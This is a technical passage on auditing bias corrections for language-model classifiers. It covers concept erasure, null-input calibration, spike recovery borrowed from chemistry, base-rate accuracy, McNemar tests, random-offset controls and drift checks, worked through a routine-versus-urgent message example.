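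LEACE made collapsed lungs harder for a linear classifier to detect. The classifier's AUROC, which is the probability that a random image with the condition scores higher than one without, fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The tube was still detectable. Among images with the same diagnosis, the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network separated those with and without a tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. A neural network could still detect collapsed lungs almost as well as before (0.897, down from 0.918), so LEACE had mostly made the information harder for linear classifiers to use rather than removing it.

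Their remedy is to change the baseline by comparing images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis, rather than across all images, and erasing only those differences. This raised the linear AUROC back to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as LEACE did, at 0.767. The method requires labels for both the task and the concept, and enough images in every combination (only about 100 training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung). On 85 pairs of facial attributes, the overall gain over LEACE was small and not statistically significant. Most of these pairs were only weakly correlated, so LEACE had removed little useful information.

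## Checking that bias was removed and signal kept

A correction can balance a model's answers by removing bias or by removing knowledge, and counting the answers won't show which it removed. The six-step audit below helps tell the two apart. For each step, it gives a result that means the user should not deploy the correction. The running example is a model that sorts messages into routine and urgent.

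### Agreement between nulls

The first step is to run several kinds of null input through the prompt, such as "N/A", an empty string and random words from real messages. If the resulting log-odds in favour of "routine" are 0.48, 1.10 and −0.20, their average is 0.46 and their standard deviation is 0.65. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of three, which is 0.38.

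An offset of 0.46 ± 0.38 from only three null readings is hardly distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 2.1, so even the direction of the correction is in doubt. If further null readings had the same average and spread, the interval would exclude zero once there were 11 in all. Subtracting the average is not justified until the interval excludes zero.

The disagreement affects only some messages. A message with raw log-odds of 3 stays routine under all three nulls, while one with 0.8 becomes urgent under the second null and stays routine under the other two. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in models compressed to save memory, where the number of changed decisions depends on how many were close calls. Counting the messages with raw log-odds between −0.20 and 1.10 therefore helps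 show how much the choice of null matters. If there are very few, neither that choice nor the correction itself makes much difference.

Nulls can share an error, as the null strings and null prompts did in Guo and Yuan's tests, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. A low prior share, meaning that the nulls capture little of the model's bias on real inputs, can reveal a shared error.

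### Spike recovery

Chemists test a method by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample (spiking) and measuring how much of it the method detects. The percentage of the added amount that is detected is called the recovery.

The European Commission's *Analytical Quality Control and Method Validation Procedures for Pesticide Residues Analysis*, in force since January 2024, sets limits for laboratories that test food. A laboratory must spike at least five samples at each of two levels, one of them near the smallest amount to be measured. Average recovery at each level should be between 70% and 120%, with a relative standard deviation of at most 20%. For single checks in routine work, the usual range is 60% to 140%. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis*, an international guideline for drug testing, sets a tighter limit of ±15% for calibration standards, or ±20%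 at the lowest level. These limits reflect what chemists need and can achieve, so they are only a starting point for language models.

To spike a message, the user adds a phrase whose weight as evidence is known. Suppose "the server is down" appears in 6% of urgent messages and 2% of routine ones. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so it should add log 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds that the message is urgent, provided it doesn't repeat evidence already there. If the corrected log-odds rise by 0.90 on average, the recovery is 82%. A second, stronger phrase provides the other level.

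Without labelled messages to supply the 1.10, the user can compare the rise after correction with the rise before it. This tests the correction but not the model's own gain. Subtracting a fixed number always passes, because the number cancels. Other corrections can fail. The table shows what happens to a phrase that raises the raw log-odds by 1:

| Correction | Rise in the reference response | Recovery |
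|---|---|---|
| Fixed null strings | 0 | 100% |
| Batch average, 1 message in 100 spiked | 0.01 | 99% |
| Batch average, half the messages spiked | 0.5 | 50% |
| Batch average, every message spiked | 1 | 0% |
| Two passes with α = 1, phrase absent from the second | 0 | 200% |

The case in the fourth row could happen in practice. If an outage made every message in a batch more urgent, subtracting the batch average would hide the increase. In the last row, the method has doubled the evidence. This doesn't change decisions based on the sign of the evidence, but it makes the probabilities too confident.

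Another check is to add text that carries no evidence, such as a polite greeting, to the input. The log-odds should barely change. If a greeting shifts them by 0.4, the offset depends on the text, so a single null input cannot measure it.

The European Commission warns that spiking a sample with pesticide does not simulate the residues in a crop that a farmer has sprayed, even if the spiked sample is left to stand. It recommends samples from treated crops for that purpose. Pasting an urgent phrase into a message has a similar weakness. A person can imitate a real urgent message more closely by rewriting a routine request as an urgent one with as few changes as possible, which gives a pair of messages to compare.

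An average recovery outside the chosen range or a wide scatter is a reason to stop. A consistent error is easier to correct than scatter. When the bias exceeds 20%, the Commission lets laboratories divide their results by the recovery, expressed as a fraction, and a user can rescale log-odds in the same way.

### Accuracy at two base rates

The next step requires messages with known labels. Suppose the user has 1,000, of which 200 are urgent, the same share as in the population:

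| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Routine messages labelled correctly | 760 of 800 (95.0%) | 730 of 800 (91.3%) |
| Urgent messages labelled correctly | 100 of 200 (50.0%) | 150 of 200 (75.0%) |
| Accuracy if 20% are urgent | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy if 50% are urgent | 72.5% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy if 5% are urgent | 92.8% | 90.4% |

The last three rows can be calculated without further data, because overall accuracy is the average of the two classes' accuracies, weighted by how common each class is. The correction raises accuracy whenever more than 13% of messages are urgent. A test on equal numbers of each class would show a gain of 10.6 points, but users would see a gain of only 2 points.

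If the correction lowers accuracy at the real base rate, the user should stop using it, unless the errors it removes do more harm than those it adds. If it also raises accuracy when the classes are equally common, it has probably removed a correct prior, and the user can try adding the true base rate back. The bias score and the spread of accuracy across classes, which Reif and Schwartz used, can't reveal this problem because they count a correct prior as bias.

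Testing on data where the model has no bias to correct also helps. Yin and colleagues did this for visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts the response to a noisy image. They report that LLaVA-1.5's answers on the MME benchmark were already balanced, and the method lowered the model's two scores from 1,475.1 to 1,389.9 and from 349.6 to 294.6.

Rare classes need enough examples for a precise estimate. With 200 urgent messages, the 75% in the table has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but with 20 it would be about 19. The user can label extra urgent messages to narrow the margin, as long as the weights still reflect the real base rate.

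### Changed decisions

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many answers the correction changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues found that compressed language models could match the originals in accuracy even when many answers had changed from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Yin and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction report how many right answers it makes wrong.

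In the example, 50 messages became right and 30 became wrong, so accuracy rose by 2 points. McNemar's test asks whether such a split could easily arise by chance if each changed decision were equally likely to be a repair or a new error:

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 40. The 920 messages whose correctness didn't change don't affect the result. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives 4.5 and a p-value of 0.034.

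When there are few changes, an exact binomial test is safer. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), eight repairs and one new error give an exact p-value of 0.039. Five repairs and no new errors give 0.063, so five or fewer changes cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports such five-to-nothing splits and treats them as inconclusive rather than as evidence of no effect.

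The choice of formula can matter even in a large test. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two models on 10,042 questions and got a p-value of 0.049 from the approximate formula and 0.054 from the exact one. Kotawala also gives a formula for how many test items a comparison needs:

items needed = 7.85 × ( share of items that changed − gain² ) / gain²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level. Here the share is 0.08 and the gain is 0.02, so the user would need about 1,560 messages. A test on 1,000 messages could easily have missed a real gain of this size.

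These calculations assume that the messages are independent. If one customer sent 20 of the 80 changed messages, those 20 provide less evidence than 20 messages from different customers would. When Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions from the same subject, the number of close rankings on one leaderboard that the data could not settle rose from four to six out of nine.

Some changes may have nothing to do with the correction. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures a noise floor by rerunning an unmodified model with the inputs in different orders and batch sizes. A correction method needs this check if it reruns the model, but not if it only subtracts from saved log-odds.

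The user should not apply the correction if the errors it fixes do not clearly outnumber the new ones, or if the new errors fall in a class where they are too harmful. With two labels and a fixed offset, the new errors always fall in one class, because every changed label moves in the same direction. In this example, all 30 new errors are routine messages that the model now labels urgent. With more labels, or an offset that varies, the user has to check which classes the new errors fall in.

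### Random offsets and correction strength

An offset might help by luck, so the next step is to compare it with a random one of the same size. With two labels, the random offset can only equal the real one or its opposite, which makes a poor test. With four labels, the user can try all 24 ways of assigning the four measured offsets to the labels. If the offsets are all different and carry no information, the real assignment will do best about one time in 24, or 4%. Ok and colleagues used this kind of control with option letters.

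For a correction that varies from input to input, a better control is the one that Bendre and colleagues used on visual contrastive decoding, which replaces the correction with its own average. They also tried it on two other image methods:

| Source of the reference response | Separate shift for each question | Average shift for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| Least relevant parts of the image | 85.89% | 86.43% |
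| Misleading instruction | 85.04% | 84.93% |

Only the third method did better with separate shifts, by 0.11 points, and it was still less accurate than the uncorrected model at 85.47%.

Bendre and colleagues also checked that they could have detected a useful correction. They tested whether each method pushed false yeses towards "no" more than correct ones, and found almost no difference for the noisy-image method. They then added an artificial shift in the right direction and increased it until their test detected it. A shift of 0.15 in the log-odds was enough, while the method's own shifts averaged 3.64 in size. This check applies spike recovery to the audit itself, and it is worth doing before concluding that a correction has no effect.

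The user should then vary the correction strength, for example from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and plot accuracy with the classes weighted equally. A peak near 1 suggests the null response measured the bias about right. A peak well above 1 means it captured only part of the bias, and a peak between 0 and 1 means it overestimated the bias. If the peak is at zero or below, the user should not apply the correction.

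The strength to deploy may be different, since it should depend on the real base rate and how harmful each kind of error is. The user should choose it on one half of the labelled data and test it on the other, because the best of nine settings will look somewhat better on the data used to choose it than it really is.

### Measuring again after a change

A correction can stop working after a very small edit to the prompt. An earlier version of Guo and Yuan's prompt had a space after the final "Answer:", and removing it changed the direction of the bias. Reordering the examples can also change the direction. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", three of their five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time when the examples alternated between the labels. When the examples were grouped by label, all five answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. An offset measured with one order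 would have made the bias worse with the other.

A new model can also break the program that reads the answers. Some models split "ancient" into two tokens. In one of Guo and Yuan's tests, a program that looked only at the first token recorded no "ancient" answers, although the model had answered "ancient" for all 200 inputs.

Few corrections still work on a different model or prompt, so the whole audit should be repeated after either change. Providers of commercial models may also update them without notice. The European Commission's rules for laboratories suggest a routine for catching such changes. Laboratories measure known standards at the start and end of each run, and if the two readings of a standard differ by more than 30%, they should re-analyse the affected samples. If a periodic recovery check fails, they must treat every result since the last successful check as potentially wrong.

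A user can likewise run the same nulls and spiked messages before and after each batch. An unchanged model gives nearly identical responses each time, so even a shift from 0.48 to 0.60 in the response to the same null means something has changed. The user should then suspend the correction and hold back the results produced since the last good check.

The response to a fixed null such as "N/A" doesn't depend on the real messages, so it can't be used to detect a change in them. To detect one, the user can track the average log-odds on real messages. If this average moves while the null responses stay the same, either the base rate or the style of the messages has changed, and the user needs a fresh labelled sample to find out which.

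### What is possible without labels

Without labels, a user can still compare nulls, measure how much of a spike survives the correction, count changed decisions and watch for drift. These checks don't show whether the changed decisions are better. A more even mix of answers doesn't show this either, since some of Guo and Yuan's collapsed classifiers were still guessing after the batch average had balanced their answers. Chemists have the same problem with methods that don't allow a recovery test. According to the European Commission, the laboratory can then measure only how well repeated results agree, and it usually assumes a bias of zero, "although this is not necessarily the case".

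A user can estimate the change in accuracy from a small number of labels by labeling only messages whose decisions changed. When there are only two classes, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, and the other messages cannot affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a correction changes the decisions on 8,000 of 100,000 messages. The user labels a random 200 of the 8,000 and finds that 125 changes corrected errors, or 62.5%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 69%. The correction has therefore raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and the gain is probably between 0.9 and 3.1 points.
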